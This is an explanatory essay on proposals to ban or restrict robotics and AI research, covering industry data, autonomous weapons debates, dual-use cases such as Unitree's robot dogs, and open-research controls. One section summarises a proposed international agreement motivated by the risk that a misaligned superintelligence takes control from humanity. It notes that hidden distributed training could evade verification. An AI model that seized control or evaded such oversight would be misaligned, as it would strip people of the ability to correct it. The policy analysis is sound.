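# Should robot development be halted or restricted? Research bans, one-country rules and international agreement

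## What would be halted, and what kinds of restriction are there?

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them. Some people think parts of robotics, and parts of the AI research it draws on, are dangerous enough to forbid. Their opponents answer that a ban would give up too much, that nobody could define precisely what it covered, or that the work would continue in another country. The dispute raises three questions: whether any research is bad enough to forbid, whether a rule in one place helps if other places carry on, and whether rival powers can agree on limits. These questions are hard to answer without first settling exactly what would stop, and at what point.

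### The machine and its software

The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), defines a robot in its standard vocabulary as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. In plainer words, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, partly under software control. This definition is broad enough to include both a welding arm and a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat.

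One example of a robot is a four-legged inspection machine, about the size of a large dog, that walks through an electricity substation and photographs the gauges. Its frame holds a battery, and electric motors drive the joints, usually three to each leg. Cameras and a laser scanner measure what lies ahead, and a motion sensor detects tilt so that the machine can recover when a foot slips. Software processes these measurements many times a second and sends each motor its next command. A legged robot is any machine that moves on one or more legs. A humanoid robot has a human-like body, though some humanoids roll on wheels. The ISO definition counts the control system as part of the robot, and ISO's draft revision keeps that wording, so a law that used this definition would cover the software as well as the hardware.

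Most robots still run scripted software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, left the large majority of industrial robots out of its 2026 assessment of autonomous machines because they follow scripted routines or a person controls them remotely. The newer kind of controller, a vision-language-action model, takes in a camera image and an instruction in ordinary words, outputs a short series of motor commands, then repeats with the next image. Developers usually start with a model already trained on huge quantities of text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. An AI model that controls a physical body in this way is called embodied AI.

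The recordings are slow to make. A Reuters investigation, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), described a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, where a dozen people in headsets guided humanoids through sorting crates and making coffee. A novice might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced trainer might need 50.

Because of these controllers, limits on AI models and limits on robots overlap. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested such models on real robot arms, and one of them was an adapted version of Qwen3-VL, a general model for text and images from the Chinese company Alibaba. A law that stopped Alibaba from releasing Qwen3-VL would also have taken away a robot controller, even if the law never mentioned robots. But the version in the study has only about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far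 fewer than the largest chatbots, so a law aimed only at the largest models would miss it. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti and the arms-control researcher Vincent Boulanin point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that open models increasingly work across different robot bodies and kinds of sensor, which reduces the engineering a would-be misuser has to do. Restricting one type of robot body does little to restrict a controller that can also run on others.

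An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A small drone that uses its camera to choose a vehicle and then dives at it meets this definition, but a four-legged robot with a rifle that a soldier aims by remote control does not. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

### Where a rule applies, and how

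A restriction can apply to basic research, development, production, sale, export or use. Basic research might be a paper on how a leg recovers from a slip, and development turns the result into a working prototype. Restricting basic research affects many uses, since the paper on slips serves a rescue robot as well as an armed one. Restrictions on later stages are narrower, but by then the machines and the know-how exist. Righetti and Boulanin note that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a mature software package, which is a reason to worry more about the later stages. The stages can also overlap in robotics. A laboratory that posts working control code on a public website has done research, released a finished product and exported it worldwide.

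Righetti and Boulanin found no regulation specific to robotics research and little guidance for it. Nuclear and biological research, by comparison, are subject to rules about who may do certain work, where they may do it and whether they may publish it.

People often use "ban" to mean any of five different kinds of restriction. Strictly, a ban is a prohibition with no end date. Under the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for example, the states that joined may not use laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, or hand them to anyone else. A moratorium lasts for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The US government imposed one in 2014, when it stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and lifted it in 2017 once it had a review procedure.

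A licence allows an activity only for those who get permission first. From 29 December 2026, exporters in China will need one to ship certain legged robots, joints, software and technologies abroad, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A product standard keeps a product legal but sets requirements it must meet. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, under which a robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on and carry a tamper-proof identifier. A voluntary pledge binds only those who make it. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics organisations signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots.

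Here is what five invented rules, one of each kind, would do to the substation robot.

| Rule | What it would forbid | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on arming legged robots | Mounting a weapon on the machine, for everyone and for good | Inspection rounds, research, production, sale, unarmed exports |
| Moratorium on legged robots in public streets until a safety test exists | Walking the machine along the road to the next substation, for now | Work behind the substation fence, laboratory trials |
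| Export licence | Shipping the machine or its listed parts abroad without a permit | Manufacture and use at home, exports with a permit |
| Product standard that requires an emergency stop and a permanent identifier | Selling a version that lacks either | Any version that has both, whatever the buyer does with it |
| Maker's pledge not to arm its robots | Nothing in law; the maker gives its word not to arm them | Rival makers, and a buyer who fits a weapon in his own workshop |

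None of these rules restricts research on walking. A research ban would outlaw studies like the paper on slips but let robots already in substations continue their rounds.

The labels can mislead too, because a licence that officials never grant is a ban in practice, and so is a moratorium whose conditions nobody can meet. Definitions based on body shape also leave gaps. If a rule covered only four-legged machines, an operator could use a humanoid for inspections instead. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 demonstrated the inspection of a power facility at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026.

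### How big the industry is

Most working robots don't look like dogs or people. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The United States came second with almost 38,500. Japan installed 36,219, South Korea 30,000, Germany fewer than 25,000 and India almost 10,500. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of China's new robots, and foreign firms supplied the rest. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026.

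Sales figures for robots outside factories depend heavily on which machines are counted. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines. A law against "robots" that didn't define the term further would cover all of these.

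Humanoids draw the most attention in the industry, but the figures for them conflict. Global Times reported that China produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and that an industry ministry official expected the full-year total to pass 100,000. A Chinese industry body also put shipments at more than 40,000, which it called 97% of the world total, but it did not disclose how it counted, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The market research firm Smart Analytics Global counted only about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the same six months, less than half the industry body's figure for China alone, according to China Daily's *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (2026).

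The 2025 figures also conflict. One report put Chinese shipments at about 14,400, and Unitree's listing prospectus shows 5,511 for that company alone, but the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales worldwide. Much of the difference is probably due to the federation's definition, which covered only full-size machines, above 140 cm, for commercial and professional work. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* adds that the federation left out consumer and military humanoids. Any limit on production would first need a rule for which robots count.

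The two counts for 2026 agree on China's share. If 97% is right, all other countries together shipped between about 600 and 1,200 humanoids in six months, depending on which total is used. A production limit on humanoids that every country except China adopted would therefore cover about 3% of current output. Tesla and Figure AI, the best-known American makers, are well behind AgiBot (about 8,400 units) and Unitree (about 5,900). China's lead in four-legged robots is smaller but still large. Its industry ministry claims nearly 70% of global sales, according to Global Times' *China has over 400 humanoid robot models, surpassing half of global supply* (2026).

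### What robots can and cannot do in 2026

Robots are most reliable where conditions stay the same, which is why factories have millions of them. Learned controllers are now also fairly good at simple jobs on a table. The best model in *Beyond Data Scaling* succeeded in 92.5% of short one-armed tasks of a familiar kind, against 77.5% for the adapted Qwen model, which didn't get an extra round of pre-training. Each task had only ten trials, so one failure changes its score by ten points and the exact figures mean little. The gap was widest for objects that change shape in the gripper.

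Robots do less well on longer jobs. *RxBrain* (2026) ran 100 trials on each of three household tasks with several steps. Two well-known controllers from the American company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, had average success rates of 68% and 82%. Cheap hardware makes results worse, or at least more uneven. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that success rates on a low-cost arm were 70–95% for moving a pen and 0–10% for sorting objects by colour, with π0.5 among the models that could barely do the sorting.

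The often-repeated claim that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks seems to rest on a simulation result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes the claim and contrasts the figure with 89.4% on a benchmark that runs in simulation. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the 12% to the top team's 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of household activities. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* describes the contest built on that set as 50 tasks in a simulated home. The figure therefore shows how hard long chores are for current controllers, but it does not measure how often robots fail in real homes.

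Humanoids do little work so far. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told an industry panel in March 2026 that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working". Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, one of the largest Chinese makers, concedes that its Walker S2, built for repetitive jobs such as stacking boxes, is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. Carmakers run pilots with a handful or a few dozen robots per plant, The Straits Times reported, and many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted them for training data.

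All of this concerns chores and factory work, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous robots could be. A drone that misses one target in five is still a weapon, even though a robot that dropped plates that often would be useless in a kitchen. Righetti and Boulanin judge that any motivated person or group could already build a mobile weapon from open-source designs and off-the-shelf parts.

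## Why would anyone forbid research on robots and AI?

Most people who want to stop research on robots or AI worry more about what the research could lead to than about today's machines. Their four main arguments since 2000 have been about machines that copy themselves, cheap autonomous weapons, robots that build robots, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work).

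### Machines that copy themselves

The best-known call to stop came from inside the computer industry. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should deliberately stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

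Joy worried about three fields: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (which aims to build machines the size of molecules) and robotics. He thought the products of all three could reproduce. A bomb explodes only once, but if a machine built one copy of itself a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than a thousand machines after ten days and more than a million after twenty. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and thought it would then be only a small step to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

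Joy also worried about who could build such things. At least at first, nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Knowledge can also be copied at almost no cost. Companies were developing the technologies for profit, which made it hard to imagine confining the work to government laboratories.

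Joy considered alternatives. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a system could malfunction and attack living things. He also rejected emigration into space, because it would leave most people behind and the danger might follow those who left. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic option.

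Critics disputed nearly every step of the argument. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter, let alone able to reproduce. According to the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he also pointed out that people can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge in advance which inventions to give up. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that enforcing it would create a dystopia. He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are relatively easy to detect.

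Of the replies to Joy, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) did most to narrow the dispute. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed that self-replicating technology was feasible and dangerous, but he objected to giving up whole fields. Many separate industries arrive at nanotechnology as they make their parts smaller, for instance, so a government couldn't close it like a single project. Biotechnology could produce a deadly germ, but it has also produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments. He thought a broad ban would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

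Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His examples included a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything able to reproduce in the natural environment, and a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Under a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, so whoever ran the server could stop the copying. A similar rule for robots might allow a factory robot that assembles other robots but forbid one that could do so without outside permission.

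Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. They also copy themselves, yet he put the damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit that people get from computers and networks. Joy had already noted that a computer virus can at worst disable machines or a network, whereas a physical replicator could do physical damage. Kurzweil replied that a deadlier threat would bring a far stronger response. But antivirus software improved through a long series of failures, and nobody could learn that way from a replicator that caused its full damage the first time.

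Kurzweil had nevertheless accepted Joy's principle that there are things people should not build. They still disagreed about how broad the prohibition should be.

Joy's argument has held up only in part for robots. No robot in 2026 can make a copy of itself from raw materials, and building one takes much more than knowledge. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that a humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and that the world's supply of precise ones is limited. But the software can be copied as freely as Joy feared, and someone who only wants a weapon doesn't need self-replication, since open designs and shop-bought parts are probably enough.

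### Cheap weapons for everyone

In July 2015 a large group of AI and robotics researchers issued an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. They were worried about an arms race in weapons that choose their own targets. They wrote that such weapons would be feasible within years and would need no costly or scarce raw materials. They expected that if one major power pushed ahead, the others would follow, and mass production would make the weapons cheap. The weapons would then reach the black market, and after that terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought they were especially well suited to assassinations and to killing members of a particular ethnic group.

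The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would forbid a kind of weapon while leaving research on robots legal. But they also wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so. In The Conversation, one researcher who refused to sign took this as a call for the whole field to withdraw from the subject. The researcher argued that AI had military origins anyway, in Alan Turing's codebreaking work at Bletchley Park, and that AI researchers were best placed to find out whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian.

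The roboticist Ronald Arkin raised a more serious objection in his counterpoint to Communications of the ACM's *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, arguing that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Human soldiers kill civilians out of anger and by mistake. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it hasn't identified a target. It could also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. Arkin said this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He wanted to limit autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, and keep human soldiers alongside them. Until researchers knew whether robots could do better than people, he preferred a moratorium to a ban.

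The journalist Evan Ackerman compared armed robots with self-driving cars in an article quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. He argued that if a car is even 5% more likely to keep you safe than your own driving, you should let it drive. If armed robots could reduce casualties, he asked, aren't people obliged to develop them?

Toby Walsh, who helped publish the letter, answered another critic in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation. He complained mainly that opponents of a ban never described where the arms race would end. George Dvorsky, the signatory who wrote the Gizmodo article, added that Ackerman had considered only robots that stay within their ethical programming.

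Arkin had in mind an army that wants to obey the laws of war and will pay for software that helps it do so, while the letter's signatories were thinking of everyone who would get such weapons later. That army could have autonomous weapons that are more careful than its soldiers, but the technology could still do more harm overall if a militia could buy a thousand of them. So even if Arkin's research succeeded, it would not resolve the signatories' objection.

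Walsh was answering the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had argued in The Conversation's *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015) that UN bans are "virtually useless" because bad actors ignore them. Walsh replied that stigma limits the use even of weapons that some states keep. Galliott had also pointed out that navies already use automatic weapons such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Walsh said the letter covered only offensive weapons, so the Phalanx would stay legal. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a gun that protects a ship in harbour can also protect one on its way to attack. IEEE Spectrum's *Ban or No Ban, Hard Questions Remain on Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can draw a clear line between offensive and defensive weapons.

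It is too late to stop the race before it starts. Russell (2022), who signed the letter, wrote that some forces were already using autonomous weapons and that more than a dozen countries were developing highly capable versions. But the signatories' premise about cost looks sound. Denain and Rivière report that the war in Ukraine raised production of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera, to over two million a year. Much of this production began in artisan workshops rather than ordinary factories. An autonomous version could use much the same frame and motors.

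### Robots that build robots

Any AI in 2026 depends on human labour. People mine the copper, run the power stations, make the chips and replace the parts that break. If they all stopped, the AI would soon stop too. This gives people some power over even a very capable AI. Robots that could do all this work, including building and repairing more robots, would take that power away.

Robots could endanger people without being hostile. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that in a completely free market robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford what they need to live. Moravec added that governments could prevent this for a while by taxing robot industries and using the money to support people.

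Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, described how such an economy might arise in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

- AI directs human workers, for instance by telling a novice through an earpiece how to wire a machine. Physical output might grow tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers, so robot factories can build more robot factories by themselves. With present physical technology, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year.
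- Molecule-sized machines take over production. They might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The third stage is the most speculative, since it relies on analogies with living things that reproduce quickly. The yearly doubling has a firmer basis, because Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches about the same figure from standard data on US industry. As Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* outlines, he uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if labour were free.

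Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's mines, factories and power stations are together worth 100 and can produce new equipment worth 100 in a year, on top of repairs. Today a second set of factories would mostly stand idle because the country would not have enough people to staff it. With robot workers, the new set could start at once, and the total would grow to 200 after one year, 400 after two, and about a thousand times its original value after ten.

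Some robot production already grows that fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids and 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months for humanoids and every ten months for four-legged robots. The humanoid trend implies about 21,000 more in the first half of 2026, close to the lower of the two counts for those months.

But people build these robots, so their numbers are weak evidence of whether robots could build themselves. Robotic arms help to make other robots, but the second stage has not begun. Humanoids are still slower than people at jobs as simple as stacking boxes, and the reduction gears in a robot's joints have to be accurate to within micrometres.

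Even if robots suddenly became much more capable, it would take years to build them in large numbers. According to Denain and Rivière, the present supply of reducers would limit the world to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used any. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. To make ten million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots could suddenly do most manual jobs, the two researchers think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the expansion and largely leave out help from robots, which could make later growth faster.

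Slow growth gives opponents of a ban a good argument. Twenty enormous factories are easy to see, so governments could wait and step in once robots start to staff them. Supporters can reply that by then nobody would want to stop. A country that held back would fall behind one whose industry doubled every year, and Forethought lists among Binder's claims that competition makes restraint unstable. This is a stronger reason to agree on limits early than to forbid research on robot bodies, because Binder's scenario also depends on AI that can do the cognitive work people do.

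### Better algorithms on the same chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI chips, large training runs and some AI research. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control from humanity for good. Developers do not write a modern system's goals in code. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in tests, and nobody can read those numbers reliably enough to know what the system would do in a new situation.

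The simplest way to hold back an AI system would be to limit the computing used to train it, measured in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). One proposal would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the upper limit.

This limit would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take fewer than 10²² in a little more than four years, and developers would not need approval for it. The limit on chips would weaken too. The proposal would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the same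 rate of progress, a job that needs all 16 today would need only one in about two and a half years. Eventually home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing to about a seventh. That is roughly two years of normal progress in one step. Inspectors might have no warning of a future jump. An approach to AI other than deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems, might also need far less computing from the start.

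So Scher and colleagues would forbid some research as well:

- Work on algorithms that makes general AI models more capable and so advances towards superintelligence.
- Work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Ways to train a large model across many small, hidden sites would presumably count.
- Later on, if they began to look promising, approaches to AI outside deep learning.

They would exempt safe systems for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. The controller of a robot that only inspects substations would probably qualify too. A general model that can control many kinds of robot would be harder to classify.

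Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and their proposed agreement would probably require surveillance. It would keep track of researchers with the relevant skills, who they estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and an authoritarian government could misuse that power. They answer that power would become far more concentrated without an agreement, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave control of it to between one and ten people. That argument depends on how likely superintelligence is, and people who think it is far off or impossible will see little benefit in a new system for monitoring scientists.

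Other critics want to wait until the danger is clearer. The authors reply that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that waiting could make control harder. Once AI can do much of AI research, it might improve algorithms quickly enough to offset the limits on chips. This has become less hypothetical since they wrote. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. Choosing what to investigate is a separate job, but the people who do it may now need far fewer colleagues.

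The main uncertainty is whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under a limit on chips. Researchers use large numbers of chips to test new ideas, so the limit might slow algorithmic progress too, in which case a research ban would add less. But small experiments would remain legal, and some of the most useful ideas might come from them. If algorithms kept improving at close to their past rate, limits on hardware alone would fail within years.

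### When is a ban worth its cost?

All four arguments depend on the same comparison. Let p be the chance that the research leads to disaster, r the share of that chance that a ban removes, and L the loss if the disaster happens. Let B be what the ban costs, including the good that the research would have done. The ban is worth its cost if

p × r × L > B

L and B can be in any unit, such as dollars or lives, as long as both use the same one. Suppose p is 1%, r is 0.15 and L is 1,000. The ban lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.85%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 1.5, so the ban is worth having if B is less than 1.5. Here are the results for other values of p and r, with L still at 1,000.

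| | r = 0.01 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| p = 1% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| p = 10% | 1 | 15 | 75 |

The results range from 0.01 to 75 even though the loss stays the same, so two people can agree on how bad the disaster would be and still disagree about the ban.

The published estimates of p are mostly opinions. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction from any cause at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". For AI, Scher and colleagues say that many experts think the chance of extinction is around 10%, and they cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% for a catastrophic outcome. In a 2023 survey they also cite, a minority of respondents from top AI conferences (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if AI outperformed people at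 every task.

Physicists have sometimes been able to estimate such risks better. Before the first atomic test, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. They could calculate this because they had equations for the reaction, but nobody has equations for what a superintelligence would want. Even a good estimate for AI as a whole would not determine p for one line of research, such as how a robot's leg recovers from a slip.

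Several objections to a ban are about r, the amount by which it would reduce the risk of disaster. According to More, nobody could keep every company, government and hidden group away from a technology, which would put r near zero. Kurzweil thought a broad ban would leave the field to its least responsible members. If he was right, r is below zero because the ban makes disaster more likely. A narrow ban avoids much of that problem, and B, the benefit given up, is smaller because useful work can continue. Scher and colleagues think that limits on hardware alone would leave r too low, and they would accept a larger B to raise it. How far r falls when other countries continue the research is a separate problem.

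Even an L as large as human extinction doesn't settle the matter, because a ban can carry extreme risks of its own, such as permanent dictatorship or the loss of a technology that would have prevented some other catastrophe, and these belong in B. For smaller disasters, a ban is harder to justify. Suppose B is 5 and L is 1,000. Someone who puts p at 10% should support the ban if it removes more than a twentieth of the danger, while at 1% it has to remove more than half. At 0.1% it would have to remove more than five times the danger that exists, so no ban with that B could be justified.

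## Can dangerous robotics research be separated from useful research?

The case for a narrow ban depends on whether anyone can separate dangerous research from the rest. This is hard in robotics because armies, rescue teams and nursing homes want robots that can do many of the same things. A robot that climbs stairs can reach someone in a burning building or carry a rifle to the second floor. A gripper that opens doors for a nurse can open them for soldiers on a raid, and software that divides a search among twenty drones can help find a lost hiker or an enemy position.

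Navigation without satellite signals has the same problem. Satellite positioning works badly inside buildings, and armies jam it. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* describes software from FieldAI that guides Spot, a four-legged robot, around building sites without GPS, a prior map or a link to remote computers. An attack drone that flies through jamming needs much the same abilities. Righetti and Boulanin cite open software for camera navigation as their example of an easily foreseen risk, since it could guide surveillance drones and drone strikes. The overlap is smaller in some other fields. They think research on surgical robots, for example, offers less to a malicious user than research on swarms.

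### One leg design, several uses

*How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters report in The Standard, traces a technique for driving a robot's legs from published research to a consumer product and then to soldiers. Gears help a small motor lift a heavy limb, but their friction hides small pushes from the ground. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Gavin Kenneally, removed the heavy central gearboxes and put motors in the legs, which made the robot better at sensing the terrain and reacting to it. The US Army partly funded this work, which built on an MIT project that received money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

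In 2019 the MIT laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot that could do backflips. Some months earlier, Ben Katz, who helped develop it, had described its actuators, the motor units that move the joints, in a master's thesis. Within six months of publishing the thesis, he found Chinese companies selling copies of the actuators on the shopping site AliExpress.

Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree, cited the MIT work and Kenneally's paper in his 2016 master's thesis, which listed defence, security, family and education as possible applications. Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go robots were nearly identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors and reducers independently, and another former MIT researcher credits it with the engineering that made mass production possible. Unitree launched the Go2 in 2023 at $1,600.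 Chinese state television has since shown Go2s alongside troops, and a modified robot from Unitree's larger B1 series firing a rifle. Kenneally founded Ghost Robotics, which supplies US special forces.

It is hard to say when a regulator should have stepped in. The funding was military from the start and the cheap household robot came later, so a ban on military robotics research would have stopped the civil product too. Katz decided not to manufacture his actuators because he thought nobody would buy them. If he couldn't foresee the civil market for his own design, a committee is unlikely to have foreseen the rifle. Secrecy might have delayed Unitree, but Chinese manufacturers are quick to reverse-engineer finished products, and it would also have held back other laboratories. Katz says robotics has advanced a lot because such actuators are now easy to get. None of the American researchers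 who spoke to Reuters wanted to keep this kind of work secret.

### The case for partly open research

Righetti and Boulanin's paper, published in January 2026, is about what happens when anyone can download such work. They collected cases in which armies and armed groups had already done so:

- Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, free software that keeps small multi-rotor drones stable, in kamikaze drones.
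- ROS, a free software system that many civil robots run on, has a military offshoot called ROS-M.
- The Islamic State group has for almost a decade combined shop-bought drones with open-source control software, partly to get round no-fly zones.
- The US and Chinese militaries have both reportedly used Llama, Meta's family of open language models.

The two researchers do not treat every military use as misuse. Someone who supports Ukraine may well count Betaflight as a success for open software, while the Islamic State case would worry almost anyone. The researchers also warn that hackers could exploit flaws in open code to take over other people's robots, a danger that has little to do with dual use. Most ROS users admit that they invest too little in security.

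But Righetti and Boulanin think it would be "very damaging" to close research indiscriminately, because open code helps newcomers enter the field and lets scientists check one another's results. They prefer to treat openness as a matter of degree. A laboratory could release a weaker version, publish in stages while watching for misuse, or share the full version only with trusted researchers.

Their roadmap begins with education, since most technical universities have no dedicated course on responsible research. They want teachers to discuss misuse in ordinary robotics classes, for instance while students design a robot for a particular job, because students tend to see a separate ethics course as unrelated to engineering. Individual teachers could start doing this on their own.

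They also want researchers to assess risks before they publish. Funders could make this a condition of a grant, and conferences could give awards for good assessments. One method is to score the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. Drone flight software might get 3 × 3 = 9, because it is easy to reuse and could do large-scale harm. A surgical robot might get 1 × 2 = 2. (These scores are invented, but Righetti and Boulanin also rank the flight software as the riskier of the two.) A 9 would call for drastic measures, possibly including not publishing. The paper's scale is rough, and it labels a score of 3 "medium" in the grid but "low" in the caption beneath it.

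The most contentious proposal is to control publication. Journals, conferences and preprint servers could screen papers for serious risks, as biology preprint servers already do. People who want risky code might have to prove their identity and explain how they plan to use it, as companies that make synthetic genes commonly require of their customers. Professional societies could define risk levels, and mainstream venues would not publish work in the highest one.

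The robotics community could agree on which uses are off limits. Laboratories could then prohibit those uses in the licences for their designs and code. Anyone who broke the terms might lose access and updates, or be sued.

Righetti and Boulanin admit that much of this would be difficult. People disagree about how to weigh benefits against risks, and a company may judge differently from the people a misused robot could hurt. The harm from abstract research is hard to foresee. Screening could interfere with free inquiry, or give companies and governments an excuse to keep their work to themselves. Red lines would also be hard to agree on, since states are still widely divided over autonomous weapons after years of talks. Voluntary rules might lack the legal force to hold offenders to account, although they would apply across borders.

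Katz's thesis is a fair test of the plan. A reviewer in 2018 would have seen a motor unit for a small jumping robot and probably given it a low score. If MIT had asked readers for their names and purposes, an engineer who wanted to build a cheap robot dog could have answered truthfully and received the file. The controls work better for finished software with an obvious harmful use, but even then, the threat of losing access would do little to deter someone who has already saved a copy.

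### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers had already tried to limit work on autonomous weapons in 2018. That February, KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) cites local news reports that the centre would produce software for "AI-based" missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Toby Walsh, who had helped publish the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, organised a protest. On 4 April, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects. They wanted its president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

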